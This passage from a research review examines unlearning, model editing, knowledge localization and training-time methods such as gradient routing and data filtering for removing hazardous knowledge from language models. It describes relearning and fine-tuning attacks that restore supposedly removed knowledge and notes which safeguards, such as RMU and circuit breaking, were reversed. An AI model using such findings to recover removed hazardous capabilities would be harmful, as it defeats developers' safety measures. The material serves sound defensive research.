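| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

The problem is clearest in the models trained using attribution patching, which never answered "basketball" to the training prompt but still chose it in 77% of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup layers lowered that rate to 11%. This is below the 25% expected by chance, so the models may have learned to avoid the word "basketball" as well as losing the fact.

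The lookup layers had a larger advantage when the researchers assigned a false sport to 16 or 64 individual athletes. Only edits to these layers carried over to multiple-choice questions to a useful degree, and the models chose the new sport over 40% more often than after edits to the other sites. When the researchers reassigned all the players of one sport to golf, the choice of site made little difference. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers performed best on multiple-choice questions and usually performed best on paraphrases.

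Guo and colleagues then ran a relearning test on the individual athletes. They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. One athlete's sport reveals nothing about another's, so any accuracy above chance had to come from knowledge left in the weights. When the edits targeted sites chosen by causal tracing, up to 63% of the forgotten facts came back, compared with about 20% when they targeted the lookup layers. If these figures are plain accuracies, 20% is no evidence of surviving knowledge, because a model guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time.

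### How far this answers Hase and colleagues

Hase and colleagues had found that tracing a fact doesn't predict where an edit to it will succeed. Guo and colleagues reply that the result depends on the localization method. They argue that methods that measure effects on the output tend to identify the extraction components, which are easy to find but the wrong place to edit, while a method that follows the intermediate steps finds the source of the fact.

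Guo and colleagues' results are consistent with the earlier finding by Hase and colleagues. On the prompts used in training, editing worked about equally well at all the sites in most of their tasks, which is close to what Hase and colleagues had seen. Differences appeared when Guo and colleagues changed the question format or retrained the model. Editing at many different sites can make a model give a new answer, but the choice of site seems to matter more for keeping the old answer from coming back. The studies also differed in scope, since Hase and colleagues asked whether a trace can guide the edit of one particular fact, whereas Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for a whole group of facts.

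The claim that output-based methods choose the wrong components fits attribution patching better than causal tracing. In an experiment with 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and only 9% of those in the lookup MLPs, while causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, respectively. Meng and colleagues had earlier used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL and identified middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, which is roughly where a lookup should happen. So a method that measures only the output can find lookup layers, though it didn't do so reliably in the newer models.

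It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from finding the lookup site. Training the whole model left 19.6% of the basketball answers, much closer to the 11.0% for the lookup layers than to the 84.9% for causal tracing. In the relearning test, the appendix describes the whole model, all the MLPs and even random components as competitive with the lookup layers. No site let the models relearn more than 7% of the CounterFact facts, so the test was too weak to separate the sites on that dataset. These results are stronger evidence that a badly chosen site does harm than that a well-chosen one beats no localization.

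Guo and colleagues also trained new probes on the edited models. The probes detected less information about the original sport in the hidden states after edits to the lookup layers than after edits to the other sites. This supports their account, but they had chosen those layers because probes first detected the sport there, so it was to be expected that retraining them would have the largest effect on what probes could detect.

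The researchers found the lookup site partly by hand, which would be a serious obstacle for hazardous knowledge. They read the layers for the athletes off a graph and needed a second procedure for CounterFact. In an earlier workshop paper, *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (2024), they had found that automated localization allowed smaller edits but made unlearning much less robust. The site is also imprecise, covering about 1.1 billion weights for the 16 CounterFact facts. It is therefore better described as a region where the model looks up many facts than as the place where it stores any one of them.

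The facts in these experiments are also very unlike hazardous knowledge. Each athlete has one sport, a single word chosen from only three options. Hazardous knowledge consists of many connected facts and procedures, which nobody could list in full for such a search. The experiments don't show that a model looks up a laboratory procedure in one set of layers. Choosing early layers is clearly not enough to make removal last, since RMU also changes fairly early layers in Zephyr-7B, and researchers have reversed its effects too. A stricter test of whether the storage site matters requires models whose storage site is known in advance.

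Localization may also help predict which examples will be hard to unlearn. Cheng, Chen and colleagues, in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, note that the same procedure reliably erases some examples but not others. They attribute part of the difference to the circuits, or pathways through the network, that produce each answer, and they use these circuits to calculate a difficulty score for each example before unlearning begins. A developer could use the score to decide which items to check more closely, even if it doesn't show where to change the model.

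### Using editing methods to unlearn

Other researchers have used model editing directly for unlearning, by making the new answer a refusal or nothing at all.

*Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compares five editing methods with four unlearning methods. One test used real-world facts that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B had learned in their original training. Before unlearning, their answers had word-overlap scores of 0.82 and 0.86 out of 1, so both models knew most of these facts.

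ROME, MEMIT, gradient ascent, and a variant of gradient ascent meant to hold other predictions steady could all leave a model unusable, even on the questions it was supposed to keep answering. Some other editing methods were more robust. The researchers compared the remaining methods by counting how often each ranked in the top two on both forgetting and retaining. Editing tended to do better on facts from a model's original training, while the basic unlearning methods did better on facts the researchers had just taught it by fine-tuning.

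This difference matters for choosing a test. The invented authors in TOFU are facts of the second kind, because a model learns about them only when it is trained for the test. A model picks up most hazardous knowledge in its original training, so a developer who chose a method by its results on invented authors could end up with one that works poorly on virology.

The results from Hong and colleagues also favor editing over ordinary fine-tuning. They used MEMIT to overwrite an average of 47 facts per concept, either replacing each answer with a meaningless word or making the model as uncertain as possible. In LLaMA, the uncertainty version changed answers about the concept more than any other method, with a BLEU score of 0.036, and disturbed other answers less than gradient ascent did. But most answers about other concepts still changed, with a BLEU score of 0.349. The deletion was also imprecise,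 since MEMIT rewrote four layers for each concept, or about 44,000 value vectors.

*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests ROME and two other editors, IKE and WISE. IKE puts the new fact and some examples into the prompt, while WISE stores edits in a separate copy of a matrix, which the model uses only for questions that match an edit. In some settings, editing made models forget better than traditional unlearning methods did, but it often lowered their overall performance. The paper concludes that developers have to choose both the editing method and the replacement answer to fit their purpose.

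IKE and WISE suppress the old fact by design, because neither changes the weights that contain it. ROME does change weights, but Patil and colleagues had already recovered many facts it had supposedly deleted. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) accordingly classes the effect of editing as behavioral suppression of the targeted facts. It also suggests combining editing and unlearning, using editing to find where knowledge is and unlearning to determine how to remove it. This assumes that a good place to edit a fact is also where the model stores it, which the work by Hase and colleagues gives good reason to doubt.

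### Looking for whole capabilities

Developers who worry about misuse usually want to remove an ability, such as planning a cyberattack, more than any particular fact. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether abilities depend on a few attention heads. They switched heads off by setting their output to zero and measured which abilities the model lost.

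Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. Finding the five most important ones by trying every head in turn, five times over, takes 5,120 runs of a test. Bair and colleagues switched off many heads at once instead. For mathematics they used only 100 runs, each with a different set of about 20 heads switched off. They then fitted a simple equation to the results:

accuracy = b + φ₁x₁ + φ₂x₂ + … + φₙxₙ + error

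Here b is the model's normal accuracy, φᵢ is 1 if head i was off in that run and 0 if it was on, and xᵢ is the unknown effect of switching it off. With 1,024 unknowns and 100 measurements, many solutions would fit. The researchers added a penalty on the total size of the effects to select a solution in which most are zero. The method therefore works only if a few heads matter much more than the rest and the effect of switching off several heads is roughly the sum of their individual effects.

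For mathematics, both assumptions seem to hold. Switching off the five heads lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 78.5% to about 38%, while its average on four general tests fell by only one percentage point. Switching off five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about six points. On a separate arithmetic test, switching off the original five heads lowered accuracy by 60 points. Two of them account for most of the loss. An earlier study had found that one of these two attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

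The effect varied by ability and by model. Switching off five heads reduced scores on a programming test by 12 points for Llama and 49 points for the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B. These heads are necessary but not sufficient. Models also did poorly when the researchers kept only the important heads and switched off most of the others. Bair and colleagues were trying to locate abilities, not to remove them reliably, so their results don't show whether a little retraining would restore the lost abilities.

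Hazardous knowledge was much harder to localize. The researchers ran the same search on WMDP. Switching off the top five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score from 72.5% to 72.0% in biology, from 53.2% to 50.0% in chemistry and from 45.9% to 43.3% in cybersecurity. No search method they tried produced a large drop. The knowledge may still be concentrated in MLP layers, which they didn't search. They define a capability as something that doesn't rest on factual knowledge alone, and WMDP may depend too heavily on such knowledge for a search of attention heads to work.

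Bair and colleagues concluded that one of the 672 heads in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B helps the model answer multiple-choice knowledge questions, whatever the subject. Switching off this head lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.5% to 23.4%, and the chemistry and cybersecurity scores also fell to about chance. The MMLU score fell too, from 60.4% to 23.7%, but the model solved mathematics problems and wrote code almost as well as before. A developer who looked only at the WMDP scores could easily have believed that the head contained the model's hazardous knowledge.

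## 2025 to 2026: Experiments in which the storage site is known

When a method changes only a chosen part of a network and fails to remove the knowledge, it may have picked the wrong part, or changing the right part may work no better than changing any other. Nobody can tell which in an ordinary model, because nobody knows where it stores the knowledge. Comparing localization methods doesn't help, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

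Two groups got around this by training invented facts into weights they had chosen, then trying to remove the facts. Chang and colleagues had planted sentences in chosen weights in 2023, but only to test whether localization methods could find them. In May 2025, Lee and colleagues at Hanyang University reported that unlearning worked no better at the true site than at a random one. In July 2026, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues reported in *LACUNA* that a simple method did very well when given the true site. They concluded that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust.

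### Chosen vectors against random ones

Lee and colleagues first tested existing methods on ordinary fine-tuned models. One was MemFlex, which Tian, Liang and colleagues introduced in *To Forget or Not?* (2024) to make a model forget, for example, where J.K. Rowling lives while still knowing her most important book. They took the idea of localization from the work on knowledge neurons and ROME. For each question in the forget set, MemFlex substitutes a random answer and computes how training on it would change the weights, averaging over five random answers. It does the same for the retain set, the questions the model should still answer correctly. It then trains only the parts of the network where the changes for the forget set are large and differ in direction from those for the retain set.

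*WAGLE* (2024) scores individual weights by how much each contributes to forgetting, and lowers the score if changing the weight would also disturb the retain set. A third method, Activations, picks the value vectors that add most to the layer's output while the model writes the answer.

For each method, Lee and colleagues trained the top 10% of value vectors to make the model forget a tenth of the invented authors in TOFU, and compared the result with training a random 10%. A model loses more of its other knowledge the longer unlearning goes on, so comparing methods at a single stopping point can favor one by accident. The team therefore blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5% and measured forgetting and retention at each step. The area under the resulting curve is the first score in the table. The second is TOFU's "forget quality", which reflects how closely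 a model resembles one never trained on the forget set, measured when the model has lost 5% of its general usefulness. Higher is better for both, so −14 is better than −16.

| Vectors trained | Area, Llama 3.1 8B | Forget quality, Llama | Area, OLMo 2 7B | Forget quality, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |
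| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |

Random selection came first in every column. Its lead over WAGLE in the first column is smaller than the variation between random draws, but the other gaps are larger.

This comparison may be unfair to both methods, because Lee and colleagues adapted them to select value vectors. WAGLE normally selects individual weights, and MemFlex selects modules of a small added component. They reran WAGLE in its original form, which trains 80% of the weights, and it scored slightly worse than random selection on area (0.532 against 0.536) and clearly worse on forget quality (−13.54 against −11.40). They did not rerun MemFlex in its original form.

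The vectors that WAGLE chose probably had more influence on the answers than random vectors did. Lee and colleagues set each method's learning rate so that forgetting came close to complete, and in Llama the random vectors needed a rate six times as high as WAGLE's. But WAGLE's vectors apparently also influenced the answers that the model was supposed to keep.

### Facts planted in a tenth of the value vectors

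The failure of three methods might only mean that all three look in the wrong place. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right place:

1. They trained all of a model's weights on the retain set. The result is the ideal outcome of unlearning, since this model has never seen the forget set.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set. Whatever the model learned from the forget set had to be in these vectors.
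3. They ran unlearning twice from the same starting point, changing only those vectors in one run and only a different random 10% in the other.

They chose 10% because it let the model learn the facts about as well as training every weight.

They repeated the comparison with four unlearning objectives. Two were RMU and DPO, with some form of "I don't know" as the preferred answer in DPO. The third was gradient ascent with a larger weight on the tokens the model is most confident about. The fourth was negative preference optimization (NPO), which they had also used to test MemFlex and WAGLE:

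NPO loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(p / p_ref))

Here p is the probability the model gives the answer it should forget, p_ref is the probability a frozen copy of the original model gives that answer, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as p drops below p_ref and levels off once p is far below it, whereas in plain gradient ascent the loss keeps falling.

Knowing the site made no detectable difference. Across 16 comparisons (four objectives, two models and two scores), the true site did better on average in nine and the random site in seven. The average areas never differed by more than 0.007. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two sites were equally good, was always above 0.3. With only five random seeds, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but any such advantage would have to be very small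 compared with the differences between objectives. In Llama, for instance, NPO scored about 0.62 at either site and DPO about 0.5.

All four objectives leave open how the weights should change. Updating the target vectors might still help a developer who knew exactly what those vectors should do. Lee and colleagues therefore supervised Llama more directly, training every MLP layer to reproduce the outputs of the ideal model from step 1. Even then, updating a random 10% of the vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as updating the true 10%.

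This can happen because an MLP layer adds up its value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Suppose planting a fact changed one neuron's value vector by (1, 0), and this neuron has an activation of 2 when someone asks about the fact. The layer's output then shifts by (2, 0). If another neuron has an activation of 1 on the same question, subtracting (2, 0) from its value vector cancels the shift. On this question, the layer now behaves as if nobody had planted the fact, but the first value vector still contains it. The subtraction also shifts the layer's output on questions that activate only the second neuron.

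When the cancellation is spread over thousands of neurons, those side effects can apparently be too small to show up in the trade-off between forgetting and retention. But any later training that happened to move the second neuron's vector back would also restore the fact. Lee and colleagues ran no relearning test, so their result covers what a model outputs and what else it loses, but not how long the forgetting lasts.

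They obtained a similar result for invented personal records such as phone numbers, though only with NPO and three seeds. They acknowledge that the setup is artificial and that it is unclear whether the finding extends to models that learned their facts through all their weights at once.

### Personal data in scattered weights

LACUNA is a pair of models with planted personal data, published with a record of exactly which weights the data was planted in. Boglioni and colleagues, at Mila and McGill University in Montreal, built it from OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The data describes 1,200 invented people, whose details appear in made-up encyclopedia articles, social media posts, forum discussions and question-and-answer pairs.

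They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, with no overlap. They picked the weights individually, so each group's share is scattered through nearly all the attention and MLP matrices. During training, text about a person could change only the weights belonging to that person's group, while ordinary text, a little over half of the mixture, could change any weight. (Safety researchers also mask updates this way to keep hazardous knowledge separate.) With a share of only 1% or 2% per group, the models didn't memorize the data well enough to use.

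Three groups supply the facts to forget and another three supply the facts to keep, so the facts to forget are stored in 15% of the eligible weights. Boglioni and colleagues used only details that the models had memorized, and tested four kinds: email addresses, phone numbers, driver's license numbers and birth cities. In each test, the model must forget one kind of detail and keep another, because some methods did badly when both were the same kind. This makes the task easier than most real requests, which would ask a model to forget one person's email address and keep everyone else's.

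Boglioni and colleagues measured whether a method changes the right weights by scoring each weight according to how much unlearning altered it. The method's precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the true site has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight outside it. For example, if two weights inside the site changed by 5 and 2, and two outside changed by 3 and 1, the inside weight changed more in three of the four possible pairs (5 against 3, 5 against 1 and 2 against 1), so the precision is 0.75. A method that ignores the site has a precision of 0.5, and a perfect one has a precision of 1. They also computed versions that credit a method for reversing the change made when the fact was planted, and reported whichever version gave the highest precision.

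They tested MemFlex, AlphaEdit and SimNPO, a simpler relative of NPO from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*. SimNPO dispenses with the frozen copy of the model and divides by the length of the answer, |y|:

SimNPO loss = −(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y|) log p − δ)

Here δ is an optional margin. SimNPO pushes hard on answers to which the model still gives a high probability, and hardly at all on answers that have become unlikely. With the β of 10 used in the LACUNA tests and no δ, the push is 0.95 for an answer whose tokens typically have a probability of 99%, but only 0.002 when the typical probability is 50%. Fan and colleagues had found SimNPO more resistant to relearning than NPO.

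The fourth method, OracleGrad, is given the true storage site and changes only that site. It uses a basic objective that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The table gives the results for email addresses. "Still correct" is the share of tokens in the forgotten addresses that the model still predicts.

| Method | Precision, 1B | Still correct, 1B | MMLU change, 1B | Still correct, 7B | MMLU change, 7B |
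|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | +0.1 | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | −1.5 | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | −1.8 | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | −1.2 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

SimNPO made the model forget most of the addresses with a precision barely above chance. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' conclusion that a model can stop giving an answer without any particular change to the weights that store it. MemFlex in the 7B model is stronger evidence, since it caused as much forgetting as OracleGrad with a precision of exactly 0.500. It also greatly lowered the model's confidence in the answers it was supposed to keep, although the model usually still ranked them first.

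OracleGrad kept the retained answers intact in both models. In the 7B model, it also preserved general ability far better than SimNPO, which lost between 25 and 31 points on MMLU, depending on the kind of data, while OracleGrad never lost more than 1.5. Boglioni and colleagues describe SimNPO's loss of general ability as slight, which fits the 1B model but not the 7B model.

### Whether the data came back

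Boglioni and colleagues then trained each unlearned model further on personal data about other people and asked it for the unlearned details 200 times. They counted how many of the 100 people in the unlearned data had at least one detail leaked.

MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked a large share of email addresses, SimNPO leaked a smaller share, and OracleGrad leaked the smallest. Boglioni and colleagues see this as encouraging evidence that precision is associated with real erasure. But for phone numbers and driver's licenses, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, despite having almost none of OracleGrad's precision.

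The exception is important, even though it appears in a footnote. Email addresses often contain the person's name, so some of the "leaks" in 200 attempts may be good guesses. A driver's license number can't be guessed from a name, so a leaked one is the best evidence that the data survived. For these numbers, knowing the storage site brought no visible benefit over SimNPO.

The attack was also mild. It reused the procedure that had first taught the models to answer questions, which trains small added components in the last two layers. The planted data is all in earlier layers, so the attack could bring out what those layers still computed but couldn't repair them. An attacker with the weights could retrain the whole network. Boglioni and colleagues say the attack may be too weak to reveal much in the 7B model.

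### Why the two studies disagree

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Lee and colleagues tested the same objective at two sites of equal size. Boglioni and colleagues compared OracleGrad, which is given the storage site, with methods that also differ from it in objective, number of weights they may change, and amount of training. SimNPO, for example, could change every weight in the 7B model and ran at twice OracleGrad's learning rate. OracleGrad may have preserved general ability because it was given the data's location, or updating any 15% of the weights might have worked as well because the other 85% would stay unchanged. Running the OracleGrad objective on a random 15% of the weights would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper and its appendices report no such run.

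If the advantage is real, the most likely reason is that LACUNA stores details about the people to forget and the people to remember in different weights. In the models that Lee and colleagues built, every weight had first learned from the retain set, including the weights that later learned the forget set, so unlearning at the true storage site could also damage retained facts. In LACUNA, OracleGrad can't change the weights that hold details about the people to remember.

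*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) supports this explanation. Wybitul and colleagues trained six small models on Wikipedia, using masked updates to push biology into a few designated weights. The share of training that used masking ranged from none to all. The larger the share, the more a model's internal states for biology differed from those for other subjects. They then applied three unlearning methods, none of which used the location of the designated weights. For the same amount of forgetting, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the least separated model with RMU or weighted gradient ascent, and somewhat less than it with the third method. Wybitul and colleagues note that masking may have changed the models in other ways too, but separation seems to help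 even when a method doesn't use the storage site, and it should help more when the method does.

The two studies also planted facts in different units. Lee and colleagues used whole value vectors, the units that most theories of factual recall use to describe storage. In LACUNA, about 15% of the numbers in nearly every value vector belong to the forget site, so no choice of vectors, modules or layers can contain much more of the site than another choice of the same size. MemFlex and AlphaEdit select weights in these units. Their precision of 0.5 was therefore close to inevitable and is weak evidence about how well they would locate knowledge stored through ordinary training. Boglioni and colleagues also planted data in whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorized it equally well, but all the unlearning experiments used scattered weights.

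*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence so far that how the facts got into the model matters. The paper compares ten ways of choosing value vectors, always with the same number of weights. On data derived from TOFU, random choice ranked third with both NPO and SimNPO, far ahead of WAGLE. On LACUNA's 7B model, random choice ranked ninth with NPO and last with SimNPO, while MemFlex ranked second and first, respectively. So a finding that random selection is hard to beat on TOFU doesn't carry over to LACUNA.

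This result doesn't show that MemFlex found the storage site, though. Because the planted weights are spread evenly, the vectors it chose can't have held noticeably more of them than random vectors did. They must have been better places to intervene for some other reason, possibly because they are more active when the model answers such questions. The best choice also depended on the objective. On the TOFU data, the sets of vectors that Qian and colleagues' own method picked for NPO and for SimNPO shared only about a quarter of their members.

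Qian and colleagues also planted 36 invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B, each either in the model's own weights or in an added adapter. Their localization score identified where each fact was stored almost perfectly, at 0.981 on the same scale as LACUNA's precision. But unlearning with NPO worked better in an adapter for 35 of the 36 facts, regardless of where the fact was stored. The storage site was the better place to unlearn in only 17 cases, about what chance would give. Like Lee and colleagues, they measured forgetting against damage and did not try to recover the facts.

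The components that matter could also change during unlearning, making a correct localization out of date. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which components mattered for a task as they fine-tuned two models. The important attention components changed a great deal, but the important MLP components changed much less. Lee and colleagues had planted their facts in MLP layers and frozen everything outside the region being trained, so this drift is unlikely to explain why targeting the true site gave them no advantage.

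Guo and colleagues had already found that edits at different sites can perform alike on the training prompts but differ in durability when someone retrains the model. The cancelling neurons in the example above would behave the same way. It is quite possible that the site has little effect on whether a model stops answering but a large effect on whether it starts again. LACUNA's results suggest this for emails but not for numbers.

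### The experiment that would decide between them

Boglioni and colleagues have released the models, the data and the masks, so anyone with enough computing power could run the missing comparison. The six groups each take 5% of the eligible weights, which leaves 70% unassigned. A researcher could draw several random sets from these unassigned weights, each as large as the forget site, and run OracleGrad's objective on each set and on the true site. Every run should continue until the model has forgotten the same amount, since a model that has forgotten less will leak more. The researcher would then compare the damage to other knowledge, and retrain all the weights on the same data for the same number of steps to see how much of the forgotten knowledge returns.

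If the random sites do as well as the true one on both damage and leakage after retraining, OracleGrad succeeded because it changed few weights, and a stronger version of Lee and colleagues' claim holds than they could show. If the random sites match the true one on damage but leak more after retraining, both studies are right about what they measured. If the true site also causes less damage, the obvious possible explanation is that the facts to keep and the facts to forget are stored in separate weights, which could be tested by building another model in which they share the same weights. Repeating these experiments with whole value vectors would show whether the unit of storage matters.

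I would expect the middle outcome, but the evidence for it is thin.

### Invented people and real science

Even if targeting the true storage site clearly worked better in these experiments, that would show little about removing hazardous knowledge. A model's knowledge of virology is far more connected than a list of phone numbers. The model learned it from a very large number of texts throughout its original training, and nobody assigned it to a particular set of weights.

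Facts from that stage may also respond differently to unlearning. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) tested this on a benchmark of 28,600 Wikidata facts. They found that models that had learned the facts in their original training responded differently to unlearning than models that had learned them through fine-tuning. LACUNA is somewhat closer to original training than TOFU because it mixes the planted data with billions of words of ordinary text. However, it still adds that data to a model that has already learned nearly everything else.

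OracleGrad also requires a list of the weights that hold the target knowledge, which exists only because Boglioni and colleagues made it before training. They acknowledge that knowledge in ordinary models may not be very localized, in which case no one could make such a list after training. For sensitive data, they suggest deciding during training which weights will hold it.

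## 2024 to 2026: Keeping hazardous knowledge separate or out during training

Boglioni and colleagues planted their facts in chosen weights using gradient masking, a technique they borrowed from safety researchers who wanted to confine hazardous knowledge to a part of the network that a developer can delete. Other researchers leave the hazardous text out of training. With either approach, the developer doesn't have to find knowledge in a finished model, but does have to recognize hazardous text among hundreds of millions of documents before training.

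### Choosing which weights learn

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control which weights learn from which text. In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. The gradient passes backward through the network from the output. Gradient routing multiplies it by a mask on the way. For a neuron with activation a and mask μ, the layer passes on

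μa + (1 − μ) · stop(a)

where stop(a) equals a but counts as a constant when the computer calculates the gradient. The sum is always a, so the neuron contributes to the prediction as usual. With a μ of 1, learning passes back through the neuron normally, and with a μ of 0 it stops there. The developer sets the masks according to what the text is about.

To remove a subject, Cloud and colleagues work in three steps:

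1. They add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. They train the model from scratch. On text labeled as belonging to the subject, they turn down the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, to zero or even below it, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. They delete the new neurons and train the model briefly on other text to repair the damage.

A developer with perfect labels could discard the labeled text, so the case for routing depends on what happens to unlabeled text. Because the new neurons have learned the subject from labeled text, they are also active on unlabeled text about it and already help to predict it. That leaves less error for the other weights to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" into a single number in the hidden state, and that number also became associated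 with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related words.

The researchers tested removal on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted it to forget every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about a fifth of the total. When only some of these stories were labeled, routing removed more than discarding the labeled stories did, and more of the effect survived retraining on 64 of the stories. With complete labels, discarding was the most durable method, and routing lasted no better than RMU once the researchers had corrected for the general damage it did.

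They also routed 20 virology-related words and word pieces, such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting these neurons initially raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology (by 1.69). They then trained the model on web text to repair the damage, and retrained it on two virology documents. After this, its loss was 0.18 above the original on virology and 0.03 above it on web text. The removal was therefore selective, but the lasting effect was small, and retraining on two documents is a very mild attack.

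### Masks that tolerate missing labels

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, changed the design. In every layer they reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons for the hazardous subject, and treat three kinds of training text differently:

| Training text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as hazardous | Learn | Help to predict, but don't learn |
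| Labeled as harmless | Switched off | Learn |
| Unlabeled | Learn | Learn |

The second row trains the model to work without the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end. The new masks also stop hazardous text from changing the value vectors of ordinary neurons, which the earlier method allowed because its masks blocked learning only in the neurons' keys.

The researchers first removed Spanish from models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In a 64-million-parameter model, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they zeroed the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into the other weights, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let the model train on all of it.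 Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

A more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model and English Wikipedia, with biology articles as the text to forget. Wikipedia's topic classifier labeled the articles, so many on other subjects still contained some biology. The table expresses each model's loss in terms of computation. For example, 38% means that ordinary training on all of Wikipedia would have reached the same loss with 38% less computation.

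| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out related subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models used the same total computation and so saw more text on general subjects. Masking removed the most biology. It kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did, but a 38% loss in those subjects would still matter to a doctor or a chemist.

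Shilov and colleagues then retrained all the weights on a mixture of biology and other text. The RMU model matched the ordinary model on biology after 13 million biology tokens. The masked model and the strictly filtered one each needed 92 million, and the model with only biology filtered out needed 85 million. The masked model may have relearned slowly partly because it was slightly worse in general. When the researchers compared it with less-trained filtered models that matched it on general subjects, it relearned biology about as fast as the one with only biology filtered out.

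Unlike RMU, deleting weights chosen in advance gave nearly the same result on this test as never training on the articles. The models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the evidence consists of losses on encyclopedia text.

### One model with removable parts

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to these methods called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which adds a small MLP module to each layer for every sensitive subject. The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A provider could switch on any combination of modules, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Filtering would require a separate run for each version.

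The separation is deliberately loose. Virology text always trains the virology module, but in this experiment it also trained the shared weights about half the time. Removal still worked about as well as filtering. When the researchers labeled only half the data, GRAM did much better than filtering. Without its modules, the GRAM model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model was as good as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

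By this measure, a model at 60% is still far from having no knowledge of the subject, perhaps because much of what any small model learns from a virology paper is general English. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and restricted versions widened with size, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on only about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than the attack on the Wikipedia models used. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

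### Leaving the text out

Filtering hazardous text out of the training data is simpler. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

Their full filter has two stages. The first checks each training document for key terms that a language model extracted from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, pass without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on examples labeled by experts examines the rest. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

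For most of the training data, however, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and dropped every document the list of terms had flagged, 8.42% of the total, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Shilov and colleagues put the filter's precision at 44% when it catches 98% of the hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

The evaluation exposed another weakness of WMDP, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a separate test, the models rated each answer on its own instead of choosing among four. The filtered models scored at chance on this test, and the researchers saw no loss on general tests outside biology.

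They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on 305 million tokens from the forget set over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that turns internal states on hazardous text away from their original direction. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing biology.

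These results weaken an objection that Li and colleagues raised in 2024, that leaving dangerous text out of training is pointless because an attacker can supply it later by fine-tuning. The attacker needs a lot of that text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very much, and their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect good data to be the bottleneck, since genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect than WMDP's substitute for it, but they say nobody has measured how much an attacker would need.

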